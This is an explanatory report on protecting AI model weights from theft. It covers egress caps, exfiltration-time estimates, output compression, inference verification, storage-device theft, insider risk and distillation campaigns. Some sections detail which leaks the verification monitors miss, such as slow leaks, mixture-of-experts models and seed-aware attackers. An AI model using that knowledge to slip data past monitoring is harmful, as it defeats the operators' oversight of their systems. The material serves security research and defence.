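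The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues goes further than Anthropic's announcement by requiring hardware to enforce the cap, which makes it much harder for an intruder who controls the software to raise the cap. Operators would set the cap according to the model's size and the attackers they expect. To leave room for useful traffic, they could keep systems that exchange a lot of data inside the protected area and remove the model's reasoning from its answers before sending them out.

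### How long a theft would take

Brown and colleagues put the effect of compression into a formula for the number of days a theft takes:

T = M × c ÷ (E × N × s)

M is the size of the weights in bits, and c is the fraction that remains after compression. E is the number of bits the service sends to an average user each day, N is the number of user accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of those users' data that can carry stolen weights. The formula assumes that the thief has broken into the server but has no physical access to it, and that the operator checks that all outgoing data looks like normal answers.

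The example is a model like GPT-4 with 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, so M is 2.88 × 10¹³ bits, or 3.6 TB. An average user receives ten pages of text a day, which is 240,000 bits. The thief controls 200,000 accounts, 0.2% of an assumed 100 million daily users, and s is 0.1. The thief can therefore move 240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1 = 4.8 × 10⁹ bits, or 600 MB, per day. Moving the full weights would take 6,000 days, or more than 16 years, and 32-fold compression would cut that to 188 days.

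Other kinds of output carry much more data. The times in this table follow from the paper's inputs, and each row adds to the one above it.

| What an average user receives per day | Data per user | Full weights | Weights compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 30 KB | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| One image | 1.5 MB | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| 30 minutes of speech | 30 MB | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
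| 30 minutes of video | 1.2 GB | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

A longer theft gives the operator more chances to notice. If the chance of detection is p per day, a theft lasting T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. Brown and colleagues set p at 0.1%. For text alone, the chance of stealing the full weights is 0.999^6,000, or about 0.25%. For the compressed weights, it is 0.999^188, or about 83%.

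The jump from 0.25% to 83% depends on 32-fold compression, which leaves only half a bit per parameter. Brown and colleagues call this level extreme and report that their method still gives "nontrivial performance" there, which is a long way from an intact model. At 0.58 bits, the small Qwen model had already lost 8 points on MMLU after repair. The same formula gives these results for less extreme compression:

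| Bits per parameter | Days (text only) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6,000 | 0.25% |
| 4 | 1,500 | 22% |
| 2.03 | 761 | 47% |
| 1.15 | 431 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 188 | 83% |

Ordinary 4-bit quantization therefore raises the thief's chances from negligible to more than one in five, while barely reducing the model's accuracy. The paper's main conclusion doesn't depend on its boldest compression claim.

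The thief's chance of success depends on the detection rate, which the paper assumes and calls highly situational. If the operator had a 1% chance of noticing each day, rather than 0.1%, a thief with a 1.15-bit copy would succeed only 1.3% of the time instead of 65%. The formula also assumes that moving more data in a day doesn't make detection more likely, and it ignores the computing power needed to compress the weights on the victim's machines. Both simplifications raise the thief's estimated chance of success. In the text-only case, preventing compression would protect the model better than a tenfold improvement in monitoring. A thief who has to take the full weights succeeds 0.25% of the time at the 0.1% detection rate, while one with a half-bit copy succeeds 15% of the time even at the 1% rate. But the known ways of making weights resist compression barely help, so better monitoring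 is the more practical defence.

A cap at the level of normal traffic wouldn't slow the theft that the formula describes. With 100 million users at 30 KB each, the whole service sends out 3 TB of text per day, and this thief uses only 600 MB of it, a five-thousandth. The theft is slow because the thief needs to look like ordinary customers. The cap would slow a much cruder theft, in which the thief ignores detection and sends out all 3.6 TB as fast as the network allows. With a cap of 3 TB per day, that takes at least 29 hours instead of perhaps a few minutes.

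### Compressing the answers

An operator can't set the cap below what customers need, so a tighter cap requires smaller answers. Greenblatt suggested compressing the stronger model's output with a weaker model whose theft the developer could tolerate. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) tested several ways to do this in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*.

The lossless method puts a copy of the same small model on each side of the cap. The copy inside predicts each token of the answer in turn, and a technique called arithmetic coding uses about −log₂(q) bits to encode a token to which the small model gave probability q. A token with a probability of 50% takes 1 bit, one with 99% takes about 0.014 bits, and a surprising one with 0.1% takes about 10 bits. The copy outside makes the same predictions, so it can recover the exact text from the bits.

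Gzip, a common compression program, reduces most text to about a third of its size. A language model with arithmetic coding reduces text such as Wikipedia articles to about a tenth. How far the text shrinks depends on how well the model predicts that kind of text. Rinberg and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for different subjects, and a small model with these adapters compressed real chatbot answers to half the size it achieved without them. Choosing the adapter automatically from the user's question preserved almost all of this gain.

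Most customers want a good answer and don't care about its exact wording, so answers can be compressed further. When the researchers had the model rewrite its answers as briefly as possible before compressing them, the compressed answers were 3.4% to 3.9% of the original size, compared with 7.3% for a single answer without rewriting. The tests used mathematics and programming problems, where a short solution is as good as a long one. A customer who wants a detailed report would lose more from this rewriting.

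#### Ten yes-or-no questions

The most extreme method resembles the game of Twenty Questions. A small model, Claude Haiku, attempts a problem and then writes ten yes-or-no questions about its solution, such as whether a particular step is correct. A larger model, Claude Opus, answers them, and Haiku revises its solution. Only the ten answers, 10 bits in total, have to leave the protected server, because it can run its own copy of Haiku to work out the questions. A full Opus answer to an AIME problem averages 1,083 tokens, or about 18,000 bits, so this method reduces the data sent by a factor of about 1,800.

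To measure how much of the larger model's ability 10 bits can convey, Rinberg and colleagues took problems that Haiku had got wrong and a larger model had got right. With the 10 bits, Haiku solved 23% to 72% of them on the easier tests and 7% to 38% on the harder ones. In a control, Haiku answered its own questions, so it received nothing from Opus.

| Test | Problems | Solved with answers from Opus | Solved with Haiku's own answers |
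|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school-level word problems) | 110 | 23.3% | 19.1% |
| MATH, algebra | 85 | 27.5% | 28.6% |
| MATH, geometry | 51 | 37.3% | 28.1% |
| MATH, number theory | 12 | 72.2% | 66.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 34 | 6.9% | 10.8% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 44 | 37.9% | 36.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 206 | 7.9% | 6.5% |

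On average, Opus's answers added only about 2 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from letting Haiku try again. The highest figure, 72%, comes from only 12 problems. The experiment provides little evidence that 10 bits can replace a full answer from a stronger model, and customers who pay for Opus would notice the difference.

Rinberg and colleagues suggest that an operator try the questions first and fall back on rewriting or lossless compression when they fail. The fallback would then account for most of the data sent. Even if ten questions were enough for half of all requests, sending the other half at a tenth of its original size would bring total output down to about a twentieth, which is only twice as good as lossless compression alone. For now, a reasonable estimate is that an operator could cut output about tenfold without changing what customers receive, though it would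 have to run a small model over every answer twice.

Making answers smaller helps protect the weights only if the operator lowers the cap on outgoing data to match. The lower cap leaves less room for extra traffic on busy days.

### Re-running answers on a trusted machine

Inference verification reduces how much stolen data a thief can pass off as ordinary answers. A trusted machine recomputes a sample of the server's answers to check that the server did not alter them. Rinberg and colleagues developed a version of this in 2025, before the work on compression.

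The check is possible because a language model's output is only partly random. The model gives each possible token a probability, and the software picks one using numbers from a random number generator. Starting the generator from the same value, called the seed, produces the same numbers. A trusted machine with the same weights, prompt and seed should produce the same answer, so if a server changes tokens to carry other data, its answer will not match.

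Honest servers also produce a few mismatches. Different chips and programs round numbers slightly differently, which can change which of two almost equally likely tokens a server picks. The verifier therefore has to estimate how plausibly rounding explains each mismatch. A thief can still hide some data in mismatches that look like rounding effects, and the method is meant to make that amount small and measurable.

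In tests on open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, the best-known result is for Qwen3-30B-A3B, where the verifier limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of the information in the output, with a false-positive rate below 1%. A thief who could otherwise have used all of the output would need more than 200 times as long to steal the weights. For a 1 TB model on a server that sends out 1 TB per day, the minimum time rises from about one day to more than 200 days.

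That baseline makes the method look more effective. Brown and colleagues assumed that even without verification, a thief could use at most a tenth of text output, because the answers still had to look normal. Compared with a tenth, 0.5% is a 20-fold reduction.

A model can process an existing answer 3 to 10 times faster than it can generate one, because it handles all the tokens in parallel. Checking a tenth of all answers would therefore add only about 1% to 3% to the compute time spent generating them. Cryptographic proofs that a server ran the right calculation would give a stronger guarantee, but generating them takes hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models the size of Llama 2.

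The verifier needs its own secure hardware and software, since an intruder who controls both machines can make their outputs match. It also checks only that the server's output matches a re-run of the model, so it would not flag harmful or revealing text that the model itself produced.

#### False alarms and slow leaks

A low false-positive rate can still produce a constant stream of false alarms on a service with millions of users. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested a simple rule that raised an alarm at the first token the 2025 method classed as dangerous. On sequences of 250 honest answers, the rule raised a false alarm at least 98% of the time for all four models tested. It also missed one type of attack completely. The 2025 paper hadn't specified how to combine results over time, so this shows a problem with the simplest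 way of using its method, not with re-running answers in general.

Their alternative adds up weak evidence from many answers. The operator first uses honest traffic to measure how often suspicious mismatches normally occur. The monitor then keeps a score that starts at 1, rises after each answer with a suspicious mismatch and falls after each answer without one. It raises the alarm when the score reaches 200. If each suspicious answer multiplied the score by 1.5, 14 in a row would trigger the alarm. The rules for updating the score keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 1% or less, even if the monitor runs indefinitely.

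The monitor detected every attack by someone who didn't know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers, with no false alarms on honest traffic. When the attacker knew the seed, the results depended on the model and on how quickly the data leaked.

| Model | Type | Leak, in bits per token | Alarm within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ordinary | 0.036 | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ordinary | 0.018 | 46% |
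| Qwen3-32B | Ordinary | 0.026 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | Ordinary | 0.010 | 6% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | Mixture of experts | 0.046 | 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixture of experts | 0.030 | 0% |

The results for the two mixture-of-experts models are the most worrying, because many of the largest models have this design. On honest servers, about 1.7% of their tokens failed to match, compared with about 0.5% for the ordinary models, so a leak was harder to distinguish from normal errors. A small rounding difference may send a token to a different expert, which would magnify the error. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis, because they compared only four models, which also differ in other ways.

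The leaks that the monitor missed were slow. Suppose a service sends out 1 TB per day, or 500 billion tokens at two bytes each. At 0.030 bits per token, a thief who could use all of that output would obtain about 1.9 GB per day. Stealing a 1 TB file would take about 530 days, so the missed leaks are within the 200-fold limit from the 2025 work. Longer monitoring might also catch some of them, since 250 answers are a tiny fraction of a day's traffic, but it can't catch a leak that causes no more suspicious mismatches than the operator's estimate for honest traffic allows.

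Verification can slow the theft of a complete model by months, but it gives almost no protection to a company whose only secret is a small update. At 1.9 GB per day, an attacker could extract a 6 MB LoRA adapter in less than five minutes. At the same rate, extracting the 26-byte adapter from the TinyLoRA experiments would take about 7,000 tokens, or roughly ten pages of text.

The false-alarm guarantee also applies only while the traffic resembles the honest sample. A new model, different software or a change in what customers ask may require recalibration, and all three happen often at large services.

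Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had a prototype running on production inference that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. While building it, the company began digitally signing all of its internal token traffic, and this revealed one rare, harmless fault. *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of its security targets, describes the project mainly as a defence against attackers who secretly alter a model. The company has not said how much the prototype would slow a theft. Anthropic also plans to run some inference in isolated environments soon, although in May it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years.

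### Putting the numbers together

Suppose a model has two trillion parameters at 4 bits each, so its weights take up 1 TB, and customers receive 1 TB of output per day. Each row of the table adds one step to those above it.

| Step | Data to steal | Data the thief can send per day | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator caps output at 1 TB per day | 1 TB | 1 TB | 1 day |
| The thief compresses the weights to 1.15 bits per parameter | 288 GB | 1 TB | 7 hours |
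| The operator compresses output tenfold and lowers the cap | 288 GB | 100 GB | 3 days |
| Verification limits hidden data to 0.5% of output | 288 GB | 0.5 GB | 575 days |

On these figures, the two defences more than offset the thief's compression. But the last row multiplies a tenfold saving by a 200-fold one, which is correct only if the two savings are independent, and they probably aren't.

Verification limits how much hidden data each token can carry. At two bytes per token, 0.5% of the output is 0.08 bits per token. Compressing the answers tenfold shrinks each token to 1.6 bits, but customers still receive the same number of tokens. If the thief can still hide 0.08 bits in each, the 500 billion daily tokens carry 5 GB of hidden data, well below the 100 GB cap. The theft then takes about 58 days, rather than the 575 it would take if the hidden data also shrank tenfold, so compression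 does not slow a thief who is trying to stay hidden.

A thief who doesn't mind being discovered can ignore verification, which slows down only secret theft, and fill the whole connection with weights. The cap is then the only limit on the theft, which takes three days if the operator has compressed the output and seven hours if not. The operator would notice almost immediately because customers would stop receiving answers, but it might not find the cause and cut the connection in time. Output compression gives it longer to do so.

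A cap must also apply to the combined output of all the servers that hold the weights. In the fastest theft that Rinberg and colleagues consider, 10,000 servers each send out a ten-thousandth of the file, which is 100 MB for a 1 TB model. If each server had its own limit of 100 GB per day, they could all finish in less than 90 seconds.

Several other assumptions in the table are uncertain:

- Brown and colleagues achieved good results at 1.15 bits with a model of only 1.5 billion parameters. A model with two trillion might withstand more compression, but nobody has shown this, and the weights in the example start from 4 bits.
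- The 0.5% limit comes from a 30-billion-parameter model on a particular set of machines. A service that uses many types of chips may have more innocent mismatches, which would give a thief more room.
- Someone has to compress the answers on a machine that the thief does not control. Otherwise the thief can put stolen data directly into the compressed stream.
- Rewriting the answers complicates verification, because the trusted machine has to repeat the rewriting as well.

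A range of about two months to a year and a half therefore summarizes the last row better than a single figure. Even the shorter time would be valuable if the operator used it well. A 58-day theft would succeed 56% of the time if the chance of detection were 1% per day, but only about 0.2% of the time if it were 10%.

### Video and bulk transfers

These calculations all assume that the server sends mainly text. By Brown and colleagues' figures, 30 minutes of video contains about 37,500 times as much data as ten pages of text. If 1% of users watched that much generated video each day, a service that had sent only text would have to raise its cap about 375-fold. A 288 GB copy could then leave within about a minute.

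Operators can avoid part of this problem by putting the systems that produce speech, images and video on separate machines, as Brown and colleagues recommend. A language model can send a short script or description to another model, which turns it into sound or pictures. Only the connection from the language model's server then needs the tight cap. Separation doesn't help with a model that generates video itself, because its own server has to send out the result. Current verification methods check text tokens, so extending them to video would need further research.

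Developers also make large transfers when they copy weights to new data centres, back up checkpoints during training, and move training data and logs between systems. Sending a 1 TB model to ten data centres takes 10 TB of traffic, and each copy transfers as much data as stealing the whole model would. Reinforcement learning can also produce regular transfers. For a 671-billion-parameter model, Hu and colleagues measured compressed updates of 13 to 22 GB per training step, so a daily cap of 100 GB would allow four to seven steps.

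If an operator exempts transfers of model weights from the network cap, a thief can use the exemption to take weights out much faster than through the answers sent to customers. Keeping training, storage and inference inside the same protected area, as Thiergart and colleagues advise, can reduce the need for exemptions, but a company with several data centres still has to move its weights between them. Under their draft standard, the operator makes these large transfers on encrypted storage devices. The network cap can then stay low, but the operator has to control the devices and the people who carry them.

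## Carrying weights on storage devices

Someone who can plug a storage device into a machine that holds the weights, or walk out with one of its drives, doesn't need the operator's network, so egress limits don't apply. File size matters only if it makes the device too bulky to hide or the copying too slow.

### What fits in a pocket

A microSD card measures 15 by 11 by 1 mm. Some hold 2 TB, as a reader commenting on Slashdot's *Chinese AI Companies Dodge US Chip Curbs Flying Suitcases of Hard Drives* pointed out. The table compares such a card with the weights of a trillion-parameter model. The copying times assume 150 MB per second, typical of a hard drive, and 1 GB per second, which a fast portable solid-state drive can reach.

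| Bits per parameter | File size | Share of a 2 TB card | Copying at 150 MB/s | Copying at 1 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | 100% | 3.7 hours | 33 minutes |
| 4 | 500 GB | 25% | 56 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 1 | 125 GB | 6% | 14 minutes | 2 minutes |

The 16-bit copy might need a second card, because formatting takes up some of the space. Kimi K3, at 1.56 TB, would fit on one card. Even the 100 TB model that Greenblatt imagined would need about 50 cards, which together would take up about 8 cubic centimetres, less than a matchbox.

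A thief who can reach the storage could carry out either the full 2 TB file or the compressed 125 GB file on a card or two in a single trip, so compression helps them little. It shortens the copying, which could matter to someone with only a few minutes alone in a server room, but the thief would first have to run the compression on the victim's machines. Taking the whole file and shrinking it later is usually simpler. Compression helps far more when the thief has only a slow channel. If verification limits hidden data to 0.5 GB per day, as in the earlier example, leaking 2 TB takes 4,000 days, or about 11 years, while leaking 125 GB takes 250 days.

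### The Miqu leak

In January 2024 a 70-billion-parameter model called Miqu appeared on the message board 4chan. According to The Decoder, early testers found that it matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open-weight model, on most tests. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was his company's. He said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had released a quantized and watermarked copy of an old model, which Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2.

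A model of this size takes up 35 GB at 4 bits per parameter and 140 GB at 16 bits. Either would fit on an ordinary USB stick, so the leak didn't depend on quantization, although the smaller file was easier for strangers to download and run. VentureBeat quoted a machine learning scientist who was already recommending an unquantized version posted by another user. Converting a quantized file back to 16 bits makes it easier to train further but can't restore the precision lost in rounding.

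The employee didn't need to break into Mistral because the customer already had the file. The LLaMA leak a year earlier also began with copies that the developer had shared. RAND lists on-premises deployment, where another organisation runs the model on its own machines, as one of five settings in which developers need to protect weights. In that setting, the developer depends on the customer's security.

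### Hard drives to Malaysia

In early March 2025, four engineers from a Chinese AI developer flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The 60 drives held 80 TB of spreadsheets, images and video for training a model, as Huang and Lin reported in *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (2025). That is about 1.3 TB per drive. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* mistakenly reported 80 TB per drive, which would make the total 4,800 TB.

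The developer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre. Its engineers chose to fly because sending so much data over the internet could have taken months. At 100 megabits per second, for example, sending 80 TB takes 74 days. On a trip the year before, they had packed all the drives in one piece of luggage. This time they split them between four suitcases to avoid raising suspicion at Malaysian customs.

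The engineers later returned to China with several hundred gigabytes of data, including the new model's parameters. One of the 60 drives could have held all of it. A customs officer looking for this kind of operation would therefore be much more likely to notice the training data on the way in than the finished model on the way out.

The company was moving its own data and model, so nothing was stolen. Huang and Lin wrote that layers of intermediaries make it hard to tell whether such arrangements break US rules. The account relies on unnamed people involved in the operation. Malaysia's government said it was checking the reports, according to AFP's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

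### Cases from 2025 and 2026

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case from 2025 or 2026 of anyone stealing a leading developer's weights, on a storage device or otherwise. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a government that had stolen a model would keep quiet and the victim might not know.

The known cases from these years involve documents and conversations. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to the US Department of Justice, Ding had uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information about Google's AI technology to a personal cloud account. At 3 KB per page, that is about 6 MB of plain text. The Department of Justice also announced the indictment of three more engineers (*Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*).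 Prosecutors accuse them of conspiring to take trade secrets from Google and other companies and of transferring confidential data to places including Iran.

In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer over an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The engineer is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had found the recorder in a USB port on the back of a television, according to Tucker's *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (2026). The company said it had "no indications" that the employee had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

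An hour of recorded speech takes about 60 MB by Brown and colleagues' figures, so nobody needs to compress it to carry it on a storage device. The specialists in RAND's 2026 study of training know-how rated spying through people as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker.

### Safeguards that work at any size

Some safeguards work as well for a small adapter as for a 2 TB file, because they control who can reach or read the data. One such safeguard requires two people to approve any access to the weights. Anthropic announced such a rule in May 2025, along with a restriction that lets only approved programs run on employees' computers. If one employee in a hundred would help a thief, two employees picked at random would both help in only one case in 10,000. The rule protects less if the thief can choose the pair, or if one employee can pass off the theft as routine work.

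Most staff who work with a model never need to read its weights, so they can use the copy-resistant interfaces that RAND recommends from SL3 upwards.

Encrypting weights in storage makes a stolen drive useless to anyone without the key. A typical key is only 256 bits (32 bytes), so a developer that encrypts a 2 TB file still has a very small secret to protect. If a thief already had an encrypted copy, for example from a backup drive in transit, no practical cap on outgoing data would stop them from extracting the key as well. RAND recommends keeping all keys in a dedicated management system from SL2 upwards.

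The weights are still exposed while the model runs if the processor works on an unencrypted copy in ordinary memory. Confidential computing addresses this by decrypting the weights only inside a protected environment that the server's operator can't read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was an important next step, though RAND judged in mid-2024 that the technology wasn't ready for production.

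Operators can also disable ports so that plugging in a drive has no effect. RAND's SL5 measures include disabling most communication at the hardware level. Disabling ports is more reliable than searching people at the door, because guards would have to find a card the size of a fingernail. Searches were once easier because carrying the weights required bulky devices, but that advantage has largely gone, even for uncompressed weights.

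None of these measures fully protects against the people who run them, so RAND adds a programme for detecting insider threats at SL3 and occasional employee integrity tests at SL4. Its experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. The risk of theft grows with the number of people who have access. For example, if each person who could copy the weights without help had a 0.1% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one of them did would be 3% with 30 such people and 95% with 3,000.

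### Staff at the companies that host the weights

Anthropic's models run in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so people outside Anthropic work close to machines that hold its weights. In its 2025 safety policy, Anthropic promised strong protection against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams. In a May update that year, it excluded "sophisticated insiders", whom it defined as insiders who can access systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access to those systems.

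In November 2025 a critic argued that Anthropic was probably breaking this promise, because its policy claimed protection that it probably could not provide. The critic said that an espionage team at one of the three hosts, with a senior executive's approval, could get almost unlimited physical access to a machine running Claude, and that a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty. The critic thought such a theft unlikely, and estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year.

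Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied the same protections in cloud environments as everywhere else and had made no exceptions for its partners. He declined to discuss specific partnerships and later said that the May update addressed the concern.

That second answer works only if the hosts' employees count as insiders. The critic took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff, and estimated that the wider reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise instead of 50 to 100. Another Anthropic employee defended the wider reading, but said he had understood "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access to the weights, and doubted that thousands of people at the partner companies had it. On his reading, the promise would cover a data-centre manager who can reach the machines but has no authorised access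 to the weights. Keeping the promise would then depend on how well the hosts' hardware resists someone with physical access to it.

The evidence on that point is mixed. Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that no employee, however senior, can read customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine the claim. The critic replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have often defeated such protections. Anthropic itself has published a paper on what confidential computing for AI models would require, which the critic took as a sign that current data centres don't yet meet the standard.

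The critic was right that the wording was unclear, and a promise that depends on an unusual meaning of "insider" gives outsiders little assurance. The hosting companies themselves may not have posed much danger to the weights, because by stealing them they would risk criminal prosecution and the loss of their customers' trust. A single employee working for a foreign government is a more plausible threat, and Anthropic did not claim in its August 2026 risk report that it could stop one.

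### What border checks could achieve

Once a file is outside the building, a thief can send it abroad over an ordinary internet connection. At 100 megabits per second, 2 TB takes 44 hours and 125 GB takes less than three hours. A border search can therefore catch only a thief who carries the file.

Even then, the officer would have to pick out one device among the phones, laptops and memory cards that travellers carry for ordinary reasons. Many of these can hold a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits. Encrypted weights look like random data, so inspecting the device wouldn't reveal what was on it. A search is most useful when investigators already know whom to stop. Routine checks are more likely to catch bulky cargo, such as dozens of hard drives or the servers that smugglers take across borders.

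### Weights, chips and enriched uranium

Proposals for controlling AI often draw on the control of nuclear weapons, which relies heavily on tracking fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that makes a bomb explode. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips, rather than weights, to enriched uranium. It treats weights more like sensitive information about weapons, and points out that governments can control physical chips directly, unlike algorithms and data.

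Model weights and uranium are both expensive to produce, but the methods for controlling uranium depend on properties that weights lack. A bomb takes kilograms of material. Inspectors can weigh a stockpile to see whether any is missing, and detectors can pick up its radiation. Someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original untouched, so an inventory would show nothing missing. A memory card gives off no signal that would reveal the weights on it, and the thief can turn one copy into thousands. Recovering the card would not undo the theft if the thief had already copied it.

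Chips are much more like uranium than model weights are, in that they are hard to make, inspectors can count them, and nobody can copy them like a file.

The comparison between weights and weapons information also holds up fairly well. Governments protect nuclear designs by vetting people and limiting what each person can see, much as RAND recommends for weights. But someone who steals a bomb design still has to build the weapon, while stolen weights are a finished product, and the computers that can run them are far easier to obtain than enriched uranium.

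## Copying capability through a model's public interface

Anyone who buys enough answers from a closed model can train a student model on them without access to the weights, as a Stanford group did with Alpaca. The buyer receives the answers through the developer's public interface, so there are no egress limits, locked ports or customs checks to get past.

### The size of a distillation dataset

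Suppose an imitator collects 10 million exchanges of 2,000 tokens each. A token averages about four characters of English, which take up 4 bytes as plain text, so the collection comes to:

10,000,000 × 2,000 × 4 bytes = 80 GB

A trillion-parameter model at 4 bits fills 500 GB, more than six times as much as the 20 billion tokens of uncompressed text. Gzip would reduce the text to about 27 GB, and a small language model with arithmetic coding would reduce it to about 8 GB. At an illustrative price of $25 per million tokens, the text would cost $500,000, less than 1% of the reported $78 million training cost of GPT-4.

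An egress limit high enough to serve ordinary customers won't stop the imitator. If a service sends out 1 TB a day and the imitator spreads the 80 GB over two months, the extra traffic is about 0.1% of the total. Compressing the answers and lowering the cap doesn't help, because the imitator's answers shrink along with everyone else's. Re-running answers on a trusted machine would find nothing wrong either, since the server never altered them. The operator can recognise the imitator only from the customer's identity and queries.

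### The campaigns against Claude

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It later accused operators linked to Alibaba of collecting 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. The sizes in this table assume 2,000 tokens per exchange.

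| Company | Exchanges | Size as plain text | Main abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.2 GB | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 27 GB | Tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 104 GB | Coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 230 GB | Reasoning, AI research |

These numbers look unremarkable when divided among the accounts. The Alibaba campaign averaged about 1,150 exchanges per account, or 26 a day for 45 days, and a programmer who works with Claude all day could easily send more. Anthropic's example of a typical prompt, which tells the model to act as an expert data analyst, also looks harmless. The company became suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

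Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and data attached to the requests. Some of this data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

All of these counts come from a competitor of the accused companies, and outsiders can't check them. But Google and xAI have made similar accusations, as Mahmood noted in written testimony to a House committee in April 2026.

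Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. Buyers there go through proxy services, which resell access using large networks of fake accounts and replace each account that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests meant to copy Claude with those of unrelated customers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported further campaigns by seven Chinese labs. Some of the labs had bought saved conversations with Claude from resellers, including proxy operators that kept their customers' exchanges without permission. A lab that buys conversations doesn't have to query Claude itself, so Anthropic can't detect the lab from its pattern of use.

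### The September advisory and the Chinese reply

The US government made its broadest accusation on 8 September 2026, in a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI on Chinese distillation campaigns. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. They also said DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it left out the cost of the distilled data.

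Some of the advisory's details can't be right. The agencies date DeepSeek's campaign for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of teacher models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek first released R1 in January 2025, before any of the listed Claude models existed. It later updated both R1 and V3, which may explain part of the list. The list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that anyone may download. Anthropic's data supports the main charge that large campaigns took place, but these errors are a reason not to rely on the advisory for specifics.

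US officials had already raised the complaint about distillation with Chinese officials in July, at meetings in Chengdu. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. This account comes from a US official quoted in a November Reuters investigation, which AsiaOne carried as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. In September, China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

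Anthropic and the three agencies both call distillation a legitimate technique, and leading developers use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic and the agencies object to covert, large-scale distillation of a model without its developer's permission.

### How much capability passes this way

A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The agencies based their "core" claim on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how much the companies wanted the data but not how much they gained from it. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* had noted earlier that the public record did not show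 how central distillation was to any particular lab.

Reasoning models give an imitator more to learn from than earlier models did, because they write out long worked solutions. Early results suggested that the gain from imitation was modest, since Alpaca in 2023 picked up little more than a style of answering, but Alpaca learned from short answers to everyday requests.

The clearest comparison is between two of DeepSeek's own 32-billion-parameter models. The one trained on R1's solutions scored about 26 points higher on competition mathematics than the one that had no teacher model. But DeepSeek owned R1 and could use all of its reasoning, which developers of closed models often hide from customers.

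Anthropic has measured how much a student model gains from training on Claude's hidden reasoning in full rather than on summaries of it. 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%, a difference of 8.6 points. Measuring the total gain from distillation would also require the student's score before it had seen any of Claude's answers.

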